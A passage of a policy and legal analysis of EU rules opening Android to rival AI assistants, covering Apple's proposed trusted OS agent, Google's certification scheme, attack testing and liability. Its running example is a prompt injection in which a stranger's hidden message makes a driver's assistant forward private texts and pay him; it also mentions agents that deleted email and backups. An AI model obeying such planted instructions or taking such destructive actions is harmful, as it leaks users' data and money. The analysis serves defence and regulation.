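The drawbacks would probably be greater on a phone. CaMeL works well when the user's request is enough to determine the plan, as with the taxi request. But an assistant asked to "sort out what my landlord wants" can't make a plan until it has read the landlord's email. Screen automation makes planning in advance even harder, because the agent has to look at each screen before it knows where to tap next, and outsiders may have written some of what it sees. Even when the separation stops a hostile email from triggering an action, the email can still cause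 a false summary.

### Separate windows, logs and undo

Computer Control uses a separate window, so the agent can work without watching the user's main screen. But the app in that window is the user's own, logged in to her account, so a message the agent sends there reaches its recipient like any other. The window would protect the user more if Android let only the apps needed for the task run there, so that an agent booking a taxi couldn't open her banking app.

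Mistakes are also harder to catch when an agent works out of sight. Apple complained that the draft let assistants act "without app switching", so that neither the user nor the operating system would see an error in time to stop it. A small live view with a stop button would partly address this objection, though people who hand over a task so they can do something else won't watch it closely.

After something goes wrong, the user needs to find out what happened. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about this and about whether an action could be undone. The operating system should keep the log, since a hijacked assistant may leave a theft out of its own log. Structured integration produces readable log entries, such as "sent three messages to this number at 14:05". Screen automation produces a list of taps that is hard to interpret without screenshots, and stored screenshots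 are themselves a target for theft.

Letting users undo an agent's actions, where possible, makes the agent only slightly less useful. A phone can hold an outgoing message for ten seconds or keep deleted photos for a month. The agent must not be able to reach the saved copies, because it could delete those too, as Cursor did when it deleted a company's backups along with its database. Undo also can't recover a secret that has already left the phone.

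### How Apple's trusted OS agent would work

Apple's proposal would combine several of these measures in one component of the operating system. Outside assistants would have no direct access to sensitive data or to other apps, and would have to send requests to the component instead. Based on Apple's description, the taxi request would work roughly as follows.

1. The user summons a rival assistant, by a route equivalent to Siri's, and asks for the taxi.
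2. The rival's model sends a request in ordinary language to the trusted agent, asking for the address in the friend's latest message.
3. The trusted agent decides what the request covers and searches the messages itself. It can exclude particularly sensitive screens.
4. It passes back the address without the rest of the conversation.
5. The rival proposes booking a taxi to that address.
6. The trusted agent checks the proposal, asks the user to confirm if appropriate, and carries out the booking.

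This would work best against a supplier that wants data for itself. A rival that receives only one address can't build a profile from the user's messages or her list of apps. A hijacked rival would also do less damage, because it could no longer search the inbox freely.

Some of the risk would move rather than disappear. The trusted agent would have to read the friend's messages, and Apple describes it as "AI-native", so a hidden instruction might fool it as it fools other models. A flaw in it would expose the users of every assistant on the phone at once. The address it passes back is also text from outside and could contain an instruction to the rival assistant. The trusted agent could not control what the rival's company does with the data it legitimately receives, which is a matter for supplier vetting.

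The trusted agent would also have trouble determining what the user wants. Apple says actions must stay within "actual expressed user intent". If the rival is hijacked, its request for the bank's messages will look like any other request. To distinguish the two, the trusted agent would need access to what the user told the rival. That would give Apple's software access to what people ask its competitors to do, and Apple would need strict rules to keep that information from the teams that build Siri.

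It would also give Apple several ways to hold rivals back without refusing them anything. Apple would decide which requests the agent understood, how much context it returned and how often it interrupted. A rival with a better model would still fail whenever Apple's component misinterpreted its request. Unprompted suggestions would be especially hard to offer, because the rival would need to know what was on the screen before it could decide what to request. Apple says developers could compete on the quality of their AI, but that is true only if Apple's component works as well for them as for Siri.

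A regulator could test for this by giving Siri AI and a rival the same hundred errands and comparing their success rates, delays and prompts. Alternatively, Siri could be made to go through the same agent as its rivals, so that Apple would suffer from the agent's faults too. Apple seems unlikely to volunteer for that. In its comments on vetting, it calls it a "false equivalence" to hold a platform and an outside developer to the same requirements.

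Nobody can run such a test yet because the agent doesn't exist. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who sides with Apple, quotes a *Financial Times* report from July that Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025 and wanted assurances from the EU before it started building. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had offered no concrete proposal beyond the general concept, but Apple says its proposal was quite detailed. As Gruber tells it, the Commission wanted Apple to build the system first and find out afterwards whether it complied. It is understandable that Apple doesn't want to spend up to two years on that basis and that the Commission doesn't want to approve something it can't examine. Apple could ease the disagreement by publishing the design.

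*Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's alarm a little hollow, because Siri AI will run on the Mac, where third-party apps already have much more freedom. This undercuts the claim that Apple can't responsibly offer Siri AI alongside assistants with broad access. But it doesn't show that such access is safe, since the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email was running on a Mac mini.

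### Where each measure would stop the hidden message

In the earlier example, a driver asked her assistant to read her notifications and deal with anything urgent, and a stranger sent a message instructing it to forward texts from her bank.

| Measure | Where it could stop the attack | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Android's current permissions | Nowhere | She has already let the assistant read and send messages |
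| Permission tied to the task | When the assistant searches for the bank's texts | "Anything urgent" is vague enough to cover them |
| Confirmation by the system | Before the chat app sends them | She is driving and says yes without listening |
| Separating instructions from data | When the model makes its plan | She asked it to act on her messages, so they have to affect the plan |
| Separate window | Nowhere, unless it keeps out the chat app | The chat app is logged in to her account |
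| Log and undo | After the texts have gone | The stranger has already read them |
| Trusted OS agent | When the assistant asks for the texts or tries to send them | The hidden instruction may fool the trusted agent too |

Her vague request causes much of the trouble. If she had asked only to hear her notifications, a permission tied to that task would have prevented the assistant from sending anything, and a plan made in advance would not have included sending. An assistant could treat "deal with anything urgent" as permission to read and suggest, then wait for a second instruction before acting. She would lose some convenience, but less than if she had to approve every step.

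Android could also block this version of the attack with a narrow rule requiring confirmation whenever an assistant sends the contents of one conversation to a number that isn't in the user's contacts. People rarely need to do that, so the prompt would cause little inconvenience and be unusual enough to notice. The attacker would then have the assistant put the texts into a web form instead, and Android would need a rule for that too. Such rules can be fairly precise for structured integration, but for screen automation Android would first have to work out from the screen what the agent was about to send, and to whom.

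## Who decides which assistants are safe enough?

Android can require every assistant to ask the user before forwarding a text message to a stranger, but someone still has to decide which companies' assistants may read the messages. The European Commission lets Google set up a certification scheme for the five restricted features. Because Google makes Gemini, it will have a large say in which rivals can compete with its own assistant at running errands.

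Google has a good claim to decide which assistants are safe enough. Its engineers know how Android's features work and how they can fail, and they see attacks across many phones. But Google also benefits from denying rivals access to screen automation, because fewer assistants can then do what Gemini does. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a refusal was honest or self-interested, since Google would give the same reason either way.

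Apple denies that this is much of a conflict. In its comments on the April draft, it argued that a platform operator is "not simply another developer with a commercial interest in gatekeeping access", because users and regulators hold it responsible for the whole system. It wrote that handing the vetting to an outside body "removes the referee from the pitch". Users probably would blame Google for a disaster on Android, but platform operators also have their own assistants competing with the ones they would vet. Apple also compares relying on users' consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes, but carmakers don't approve their competitors' brakes either.

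### What does "integrity" cover?

Any vetting has to be justified under the integrity exception in Article 6(7) of the DMA. The law doesn't define integrity, so how much vetting is allowed depends largely on how broadly one reads the word.

When a hijacked assistant forwards a driver's bank texts to a stranger, Android has worked as designed, because the driver gave the assistant permission to read and send messages and the attacker changed nothing in the system. On a narrow reading of "integrity", Android's integrity is intact and the harm is to the driver's privacy. A broader reading would hold that a feature loses its integrity when it carries out a stranger's orders, even if its code is unchanged.

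In its March 2025 decision on devices that connect to the iPhone, the Commission chose the narrow reading and held that lawmakers had rejected security and privacy as grounds for restricting access. According to Wolters Kluwer, it added that Apple could not justify a restriction "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper". The Commission considered trust a subjective judgement that only the gatekeeper controls and nobody else can verify, which leaves the gatekeeper free to abuse its power. It also held that Article 6(7) does not require examining each third party's circumstances individually.

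Certification examines third parties one by one. The European Commission now lets Google limit the restricted features to services that meet "privacy, security and integrity standards". These standards include the two grounds the Commission had said lawmakers rejected, but it presents them as an exception for sensitive features. In the Wolters Kluwer commentary, Alba Ribera Martínez calls this a blatant contradiction. She suggests that the Commission may believe Google's screening will cause no extra friction, which she finds unlikely, or that it may see agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices.

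The difference in risk seems the better explanation, since headphones, unlike an AI assistant, don't obey instructions in a text message. The two decisions are also easier to reconcile than she suggests. In 2025 the Commission ruled out distrust of outsiders as a justification in itself, but a certificate can rest on evidence about a particular product. That defence works only if others can check the evidence. Japan's smartphone act avoids the problem by listing cybersecurity and protecting users' information among its grounds for refusal.

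The change may help Apple. If agents justify certification on Android, Apple can ask for something similar on the iPhone, and the Commission will find it hard to rely on the 2025 decision alone.

### How an assistant gets its certificate

The European Commission's questions and answers and the passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes from the final measures give the outline of the scheme.

1. Google publishes draft terms by 1 February 2027 and consults other companies and the Commission on them.
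2. It publishes the final terms by 1 May 2027 and starts taking applications that day.
3. A developer applies and shows that its assistant meets the eligibility conditions.
4. Google or an independent certifier finishes the assessment within four weeks of receiving the application.
5. An assistant that passes becomes a Qualified AI assistant and can use the restricted features on the phones of users who consent.
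6. Google can suspend the assistant temporarily if it has evidence of serious harm, and can revoke a certificate.
7. The developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints.

Google doesn't appear to have published any draft terms by early December 2026. It has to write them while it challenges the decision in court.

The timetable is tight for rivals. Certifiers have a four-week limit, so a developer that applies on 1 May could have its certificate by the end of the month, about nine weeks before Google has to make the features available. A developer that applies after early July may miss the launch. The Commission's questions and answers don't cover what happens if a certifier misses the limit.

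The eligibility conditions cover what the assistant does, how well it resists attacks and how its developer behaves. The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. This requirement addresses Apple's complaint that, under the draft, a simple game could have claimed control of other apps. It may also exclude some of the safest products. For example, a voice assistant that recognises 50 fixed commands has no language model that a hostile message could manipulate, but it doesn't reason or act autonomously. Such a product may be able to apply for access through the separate process for services that aren't AI assistants.

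On security, the assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The developer must also keep up with new vulnerabilities in AI and have "policies and processes" for monitoring its assistant's resilience. Google has to turn these phrases into criteria that are transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory.

The Commission forbids "further commercial requirements", so Google presumably can't demand a minimum number of users or a share of revenue. It is less clear whether Google could stop a rival from using screen contents to target advertisements. Such a ban would protect users' privacy but also restrict how the rival makes money. Google is itself an advertising company, so a fair ban would have to apply to Gemini too.

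App developers may also come to depend on the certificate. In the Daring Fireball blog post *European Commission* (2026), Gruber interprets the measures as preventing an app such as Slack from sharing its data with Gemini alone. If he is right, a company that wants its app to work with Gemini has to accept every assistant that qualifies and rely on someone else to have checked them.

### How much control does Google have?

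Google and its critics disagree about how much control Google has over the certification scheme. The heads of Android security complained in August that independent bodies could certify an assistant without Google's oversight. Wolters Kluwer describes Google as "behind the wheel" because it approves the certification bodies, revokes certificates and chooses who hears appeals. The Commission says only that independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google".

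Both descriptions can be partly true. Google may control who the certifiers are without having a veto over each certificate. That division of power would be reasonable if the certifiers were independent, but a certifier that needs Google's approval to stay in business has a reason to please Google. It also has a reason to please the developers who apply to it, particularly if they pay its fees and can switch to another certifier.

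Wolters Kluwer's main objection is that the conditions are hard to test. An outsider can check whether an app holds a permission, but whether it is "adequately hardened" is a matter of judgement. The Commission will therefore have to review Google's decisions manually after they are made, which is slow and likely to produce inconsistent results. Wolters Kluwer also compares the scheme to Apple's review of apps that users install from outside its App Store. The Commission is investigating that review for a possible breach of the DMA, so it already knows the problems that can arise when a platform vets its competitors.

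The conditions on developers' conduct are the vaguest. Almost any company can produce a document that describes its policies. Apple cites a 2023 Mozilla study that found discrepancies between privacy labels and privacy policies in about 80% of the popular apps it examined in Google's store. Apple also cites a larger study by Khandelwal and colleagues, which found inconsistencies in 60% of roughly 100,000 apps listed in both Google's and Apple's stores. Both studies support Apple's point that developers' declarations aren't enough, but they also show that misleading labels got past Apple and Google, the two companies that want to do the vetting.

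### May Google ask more of rivals than of Gemini?

Apple quotes the April draft as requiring any vetting to apply "equally to all developers–including Alphabet". Apple objected that a platform continuously audits its own components but knows much less about an outside developer.

Neither the Commission's questions and answers nor Wolters Kluwer's account of the final text repeats those words, but both mention that the conditions must be non-discriminatory. Google could take that to mean that it must treat ChatGPT and Claude alike but can leave Gemini outside the scheme. The Commission could reply that Article 6(7) is about equality between Google's services and everyone else's, so a condition that Gemini doesn't meet discriminates against every rival that has to meet it.

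The Commission has the better argument. Gemini may not need to fill in an application, because Google already knows who built it. But a limit on how often hostile messages may succeed should apply to Gemini too, because a user can lose her savings to a successful attack whichever company made the assistant. Google should have to publish Gemini's results on any test it sets for others. That would make an unfair threshold easy to spot and show users how Gemini performs, which they can't easily find out now.

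### Suspension and appeal

According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may temporarily suspend a Qualified AI assistant if Google has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. The commentary says "several" instead of "severe", presumably by mistake.

Google needs some power of this kind, because four weeks of deliberation would be far too long if a supplier started copying people's messages. But the measures apparently require only that the evidence be consistent, and three consistent user complaints can all be wrong. Wolters Kluwer likens the power to Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps remotely, such as Play Protect, which it says have a documented record of false alarms.

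The wording clearly covers a supplier that steals data, but a legitimate assistant that attackers have found a way to hijack is not obviously "engaging in practices." Its users may need protection just as urgently. Google might interpret the phrase broadly enough to cover that case, or add a security condition to the terms that lets it act.

Google's handling of flaws in Gemini is a benchmark for whether it applies the power fairly. Google took almost three months to confirm a fix after SafeBreach reported its attacks on Gemini. If a rival assistant has a similar flaw in 2027, its developer could reasonably ask why the assistant should lose access at once when Gemini didn't. Google may have a good reason, such as criminals already using the rival's flaw.

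A wrongful suspension would be hard to repair because an assistant that stops ordering groceries for two weeks loses users, who can switch to Gemini on the same phone. The draft had called for an independent dispute resolution mechanism, but in the final version Google appoints the appeal body. Developers can also complain to the Commission, though a non-compliance case would take much longer than most start-ups could wait. It would help if every suspension expired after a few days unless someone outside Google had seen the evidence and agreed.

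### Which of Apple's objections does the final text meet?

Apple criticized the draft's approach to vetting at length, and the Commission changed much of it. Most of the improvement comes from the five restricted features.

| Apple's objection to the draft | Final measures | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent was the only real safeguard | Google may require a certificate for five features | Partly, since six features stay open |
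| Any app could claim access for any purpose | AI assistants must meet conditions on function, and other services apply separately | Yes, for the five features |
| Independent vetting divided responsibility | Google certifies alongside independent bodies and approves them | Largely |
| Vetting had to cover Google's own services equally | Conditions must be non-discriminatory | Unclear |
| Google had no means of excluding a known bad actor | Google can suspend an assistant or revoke its certificate | Yes, for the five features |
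| Vetting could cover only apps from Google's own store | The Commission's questions and answers mention no such limit | Unclear |
| No sign that expert agencies had been involved | The Commission's questions and answers give them no role | No |

Apple's concern about divided responsibility deserves more attention than it gets in the table. Apple asked who would be responsible for the harm if an independent body approved a dangerous app: the body, the developer or the platform. It cited a warning about this "many hands" problem from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. Giving Google a bigger role reduces the number of parties but doesn't remove the problem, because the final scheme still involves all three.

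*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, also criticized the draft. It objected in April that the Commission had designed access around conversational assistants, with no way to revise it as they became autonomous agents. Certification partly answers this objection, since Google can presumably update its conditions. But the Commission's timetable covers only the first version of the terms, and its questions and answers don't describe how Google may change them later.

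### What would a testable condition look like?

The Commission's 2025 decision on Apple set explicit figures for the delay and bandwidth of a Wi-Fi connection between devices, as Wolters Kluwer notes in its commentary on the draft Android measures. The draft measures were much less specific, even about wake words, perhaps because AI performance is harder to quantify. But researchers already measure how often attacks on agents succeed, and a certifier could do the same.

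Suppose an assistant meets the safety condition if no more than 1% of hostile messages make it take a harmful action. The certifier would install the assistant on a phone, give it ordinary tasks and plant attacks in the emails, web pages and notifications it reads. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time would resist 300 attacks with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an assistant resists all 300, the certifier can conclude with roughly 95% confidence that it meets the condition. Testing for a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks. Software can run most of these tests, so four weeks should be enough.

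The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. A certifier that used 300 rewordings of one trick would mostly be testing that trick.

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but developers will train their models to resist it. Human attackers have repeatedly adapted to and beaten defences that did well on fixed tests. The certifier would therefore also need unpublished attacks and a few days of testing by skilled attackers. It shouldn't share the unpublished attacks with Google before testing Gemini, or with any other developer before testing that developer's assistant.

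The condition also needs a minimum task completion rate. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass is to build an assistant that refuses to do anything. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the phone agents that got lost most often had some of the lowest attack rates.

Choosing the limit is partly a political decision. A limit of 0.1% might exclude every assistant on the market, including Gemini, while a limit of 10% would be too high to reassure anyone. Setting it at the level Gemini achieves would be fair to rivals, but Gemini's weaknesses would then count as acceptable. A better rule would be an absolute limit, set by someone other than Google, that Gemini must also meet to keep the restricted features. Google would dislike this, and the Commission might too if millions of Europeans lost a popular function.

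A certifier can check some useful conditions without estimating probabilities, such as whether the assistant's software ever makes a payment without the system's own confirmation, or whether screenshots leave the phone when the supplier says they don't. Apple cites Nannini and colleagues, who argue that access control has to be built into the architecture, where "the model cannot circumvent" it. Such conditions are easier to dispute on the facts, so they leave Google less room to favour itself.

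### Why a certificate ages quickly

A certifier tests an assistant with the model it uses on the day of the test. In Deivasigamani and colleagues' tests, hostile notifications fooled the same phone agent far more often with one model than with another. An agent that switched from the more resistant model to the less resistant one would look the same to its user, but its old certificate would be very weak evidence of its safety.

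Such changes are frequent. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. An assistant may also use several models at once and send simple requests to a cheaper one that may well be easier to fool. A certificate should therefore name every model the assistant can use. Changes to the developer's hidden instructions, the filters that screen incoming text or the list of available tools can also affect the results.

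Requiring a new certificate before each update would create a different danger by delaying security fixes. Google stopped SafeBreach's attacks by improving a filter. If a rival had to wait four weeks for permission to do the same, its users would be exposed in the meantime. Newer models are often more robust too, so slow approval could keep people on weaker ones.

A workable compromise would let developers release security fixes immediately and run the automated tests on them within a day or two. Developers could switch to a new model once it had passed the same tests, and human testers would try to attack it after the switch. They would keep the previous version ready in case the new one did badly. This would probably suit large companies, but small developers would need the certifier to provide the tests cheaply, or ideally for free, since the access itself is free.

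New attacks also appear, so a certifier should retest even unchanged assistants every few months. An assistant that hasn't changed since May could be vulnerable in September to a trick nobody knew about in May. Under the measures Wolters Kluwer quotes, developers are expected to monitor their own assistants. That is sensible, but a developer that finds a serious weakness has a reason to describe it as minor.

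### The features that need no certificate

Daring Fireball claims that the measures allow Google "no checks and balances or oversight" over outside assistants. That is too broad given the certification scheme, and the same post says that Google may do "some vetting" for wake words. The claim is closer to the truth for the six open features, especially the live stream from the microphone, camera and screen.

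As Wolters Kluwer describes it, Google's power to suspend applies to the restricted features. An assistant that loses its certificate for misusing people's messages might therefore still receive the screen stream, which shows many of those messages. Google can presumably still remove outright malware with its existing methods.

On-device models raise a related problem. Apple complained that the draft would make Google provide its models to everyone, even developers with a record of disregarding safety, and gave apps that create fake nude images as an example. Certification doesn't address this objection because the models are still among the open features, but a ban on such apps in law or in the terms of use might.

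Google could also try to justify a narrow measure for ambient data, such as cutting off an app that a regulator has found to be recording people secretly. The European Commission says gatekeepers remain responsible for protecting the integrity of their systems, and doesn't limit this to the restricted features. The Commission might answer that it has already decided which features need a certificate, but a measure aimed at proven misconduct would have a much better chance than one that amounted to a second certification scheme.

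### What could the expert agencies do?

The Commission department that enforces competition law is expert in markets but does not specialise in security threats such as hostile instructions in calendar entries. The EU has a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its national data protection authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board. Apple wrote in May that it saw no sign that the Commission had sought to involve either body meaningfully. In its questions and answers, the Commission describes meetings with Google's engineers and interested third parties but mentions neither body.

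It relies on existing law instead. The GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the Cyber Resilience Act still apply, so a certificate doesn't excuse a supplier that breaks them. But data protection authorities usually act after someone has misused data, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, as adopted, begin only in December 2027, four months after Google's deadline.

EPICENTER proposed requiring certification under that act for deep access to the system, while leaving ordinary app-level access open to everyone. The main appeal of this proposal is that Google would no longer make the decision. However, the act as adopted lets the makers of most products assess their own compliance, and legislators wrote it for digital products in general. A company could follow good practice on passwords, updates and encryption and still supply an assistant that acts on instructions from strangers.

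ENISA could be more useful in a narrower role, helping to write the attack tests and set the limits. It has no assistant to sell, so Google's rivals would find its limits easier to accept than Google's. It would still need Google's knowledge of Android and of current attacks, and probably more staff with experience of AI agents. Data protection authorities could examine what suppliers do with screen contents and recordings once they leave the phone, which no attack test can reveal.

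The consultation on Google's draft terms would be the natural time to involve both bodies. It starts by 1 February 2027 and must end before the final terms are due on 1 May. After that, developers will start building to Google's conditions, and the conditions will be harder to change.

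## Who is answerable when a third-party assistant causes harm?

A certified assistant will still sometimes obey a hostile message, and anyone harmed as a result needs to know who has to pay. At least five sets of EU rules bear on that question, but several of them provide no compensation to the victim.

Suppose that in October 2027 the driver from the earlier example asks her assistant to deal with anything urgent. The assistant follows a hidden instruction in a stranger's text and forwards three private messages to the stranger, including one in which a friend describes a medical diagnosis. It also pays him €25 through a payment app that doesn't ask for a fingerprint for small amounts. The assistant comes from a start-up that rents its model from a larger AI company. An independent body approved by Google certified the assistant in June.

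The stranger is to blame, but she will probably never find him. Several others, including the driver herself, had some control over what happened.

| Party | What it controlled | Records it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which assistant she installed, what she allowed and how she worded the request | Whatever is on her phone |
| Assistant supplier | The assistant's filters, tools and confirmation steps, and the choice of model | The request, what the assistant read and each action it ordered |
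| Model supplier | How well the model resists hostile text | The model's inputs and outputs, if it keeps them |
| Google | Android's interfaces and prompts, the certification terms and the power to suspend | Which assistant called which function |
| Device maker | The phone's version of Android and the timing of updates | Probably little |
| Certifier | The tests and the certificate | The results and the version tested |
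| Chat and payment apps | What they let assistants do, and when they ask for a fingerprint | The messages sent, the payment and any identity check |

### Data protection law and the forwarded messages

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is used. Spain's data protection authority applied this to agents in guidance published in February 2026. According to the summary in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the authority considers that the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains responsible, despite the agent's autonomy. In this case, that organisation is most likely the start-up.

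The start-up might reply that it only processes data on the driver's instructions, and that the GDPR exempts what private individuals do in their personal lives. That defence weakens if the start-up keeps her messages to improve its product.

Her consent also covers only what she wrote. Her friend never agreed, so the start-up needs some other legal ground for processing his messages. For ordinary chat it could claim a legitimate interest, but that alone is not enough under the GDPR for health data. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent reading an inbox also comes under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications unless the users concerned consent. If that means everyone in the conversation, few assistants that read messages could comply. The EU may loosen both laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed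 changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect in July 2026.

The driver and her friend can both claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. The start-up can't avoid liability just by blaming the attacker. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. The Spanish guidance would make this harder for the start-up to prove, because it advises against letting an agent process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions affecting people, all without human oversight. The driver's assistant did all three without her oversight while she was watching the road.

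The compensation may be small, though. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for losing control of data scraped from Facebook. Her friend would also have to sue a company he has never dealt with. Google and the certifier are harder to hold liable, since neither decides why the start-up reads people's messages.

### Rules for suppliers that don't compensate users

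The Cyber Resilience Act would be only partly in effect in October 2027. From 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. The start-up might have to report this attack if a model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions counts as a vulnerability. The act's design requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027.

Even then, the start-up will have few technical standards to follow. Most of the general standards are due only on 30 October 2027, and Nannini and colleagues say these don't address prompt injection. No standard covers AI agents specifically. The group writing the standard for browsers agreed to leave out browsers with agent features because the technology was too new to standardise.

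The act also concerns cybersecurity, which is narrower than safety. If no attacker had been involved and the assistant had misread a message and paid the wrong person, the act might not apply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU regime requires general safety before sale for agents that are neither high-risk under the AI Act nor built into a physical product.

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed those duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An assistant that books taxis and answers messages isn't high-risk, but it could become so if its supplier also meant it to rank job applicants.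 A supplier that doesn't want those duties has to exclude such uses convincingly. Nannini and colleagues think a line in the terms of service won't be enough if the assistant can easily do the excluded task.

AKOS notes that the amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Hogan Lovells describes them, an agent should identify itself wherever it is likely to interact with a person, for example with a label at the top of an email. Labeling the forwarded messages this way would comply with the rule but would not help anyone.

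Neither act itself gives the driver a claim for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Product liability covers software, but probably not this loss

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) looks more promising. EU countries have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products marketed after that date. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

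The directive treats software as a product, so the start-up is a manufacturer. The company that supplied the model may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, describes a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An assistant that pays a stranger because it followed instructions in his text seems to fail that test.

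The start-up could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance to prompt injection, since every assistant sometimes fails. A certificate that allowed a 1% failure rate would help this argument. The directive also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of knowledge at the time, but prompt injection is too well known for that defence to apply.

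The driver's claim fails for a different reason. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, pure economic loss and invasions of privacy don't by themselves create liability. The missing €25 is pure economic loss, and the forwarded message is an invasion of privacy. If the hidden instruction had made the assistant delete her only copies of her family photos, she would have a much better case.

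Nannini and colleagues read the directive more broadly. In their example, it makes the supplier strictly liable when an investor loses money because an agent relied on stale data. That seems wrong, because the loss is purely financial. The directive therefore helps least with leaks and theft, two of the most obvious ways to misuse a phone assistant.

### Who bears the €25?

The payment may be the easiest loss for the customer to recover, because the second Payment Services Directive normally entitles her to a refund if she didn't authorise it. If she denies authorising it, a record that somebody used her app isn't necessarily enough to prove that she did. If the provider didn't require a strong identity check, such as a fingerprint combined with the phone itself, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

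All this depends on whether she authorised the payment. The provider could say she let the assistant use the app and told it to handle urgent matters, so it paid on her behalf. She could say she never agreed to pay this man anything. The directive doesn't address software that has the customer's permission to make payments but acts on someone else's instructions. The answer may depend on each country's law about when one party can act for another.

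A larger payment could leave her worse off. Suppose the app asks for her fingerprint and she touches the sensor at a red light without reading the screen. The payment then probably counts as authorised, even though it resulted from a trick, and she largely loses her right to a refund. A confirmation prompt is still worth having because it may stop the theft. But it can also shift the loss from the provider to the user, which is another reason not to let the assistant write the prompt.

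In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payments regulation that would make providers refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. It isn't obvious how that rule would apply when a fake bank message fools the assistant and the customer never sees it.

It is also unclear whether the start-up needs the same licence and insurance as an open-banking company that starts payments. Its assistant achieves the same result, but by tapping through a banking app. If regulators require the licence and insurance, the driver's provider could recover its losses from an insured company. Otherwise, the assistant would operate without the safeguards that made open banking tolerable.

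### The same loss in Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured or processed movable goods, so a downloaded assistant probably falls outside it. Faulty software built into a phone can make the phone defective, but the start-up's app isn't built in. The driver would mainly have to rely on her contract or on the Civil Code's negligence rules, under which she would have to show that the start-up was at fault.

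The EU's product liability directive also excludes this loss, so the contrast with the EU is smaller here than it looks. The contrast would be much greater for the deleted photos. The MSCA governs whether the assistant gets access to the phone, but doesn't set out who pays when the assistant misuses it.

### Does the access mandate conflict with the EU's security laws?

Apple argues that the Commission's draft put Google in an impossible position, because other EU laws require it to restrict what the DMA requires it to open. EPICENTER made the same argument in April, calling the DMA and the Cyber Resilience Act "structurally irreconcilable" when applied to the same system features. If Apple and EPICENTER are right, Google could break one law by obeying the other, and a user like the driver would bear the harm.

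Apple relies on the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements that products limit their attack surfaces (including external interfaces), protect the integrity of data, and process only the data necessary for "the intended purpose of the product".

The first requirement allows interfaces, and the Cyber Resilience Act ties it to an assessment of the product's risks. Google can comply by exposing fewer functions, checking each call and requiring certificates. The third requirement depends on what the product is for. If one purpose of Android is to let a user's chosen assistant search her messages, then searching them is necessary for that purpose, though copying the whole inbox may not be. The second requirement is the most awkward for the Commission, because assistants operate across the sandbox boundaries between apps. But Gemini already does so, and the act contains no exception for a platform's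 own assistant. If no safe version of a feature exists, Google shouldn't offer it to Gemini either, and withdrawing it from all assistants would satisfy parity.

The DMA has a rule for this conflict, though EPICENTER complains that the Commission has provided no way to resolve it. Article 8 requires gatekeepers to comply with other laws when they carry out their duties, including those on cybersecurity, data protection and product safety. The European Commission says that its decision doesn't specify the exact technical implementation. Google therefore has to find a design that satisfies both the DMA and the other laws, and they conflict only if no such design exists.

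That could still happen with particular features. Access to ambient data requires no certificate, so Google has less room to vet the suppliers who use it. And if Google's security staff are right that users must be able to bypass certification for screen automation, Google may have to leave open a route it considers unsafe. A regulator enforcing the Cyber Resilience Act could ask why. Google could reply that the Commission ordered it to, which is a much better answer than companies usually have, but the order wouldn't make the phone secure.

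EU lawmakers coordinated some of these laws better than others. Nannini and colleagues explain that a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. With a similar provision for interfaces opened under the DMA, Google would know which safeguards satisfy both laws before anything went wrong.

Apple's claim about the AI Act is weaker. Apple cites Article 55, which requires suppliers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to mitigate that risk and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But an interface that lets a rival read the screen is part of Android, and it doesn't expose Google's largest model or the data centre that runs it. If the rival uses a powerful model of its own, that model's supplier has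 the Article 55 duties. The argument fits better where Google must share its own models, but those are the small ones on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, and Apple doesn't show that they meet the threshold.

### Is Google responsible for a rival it had to let in?

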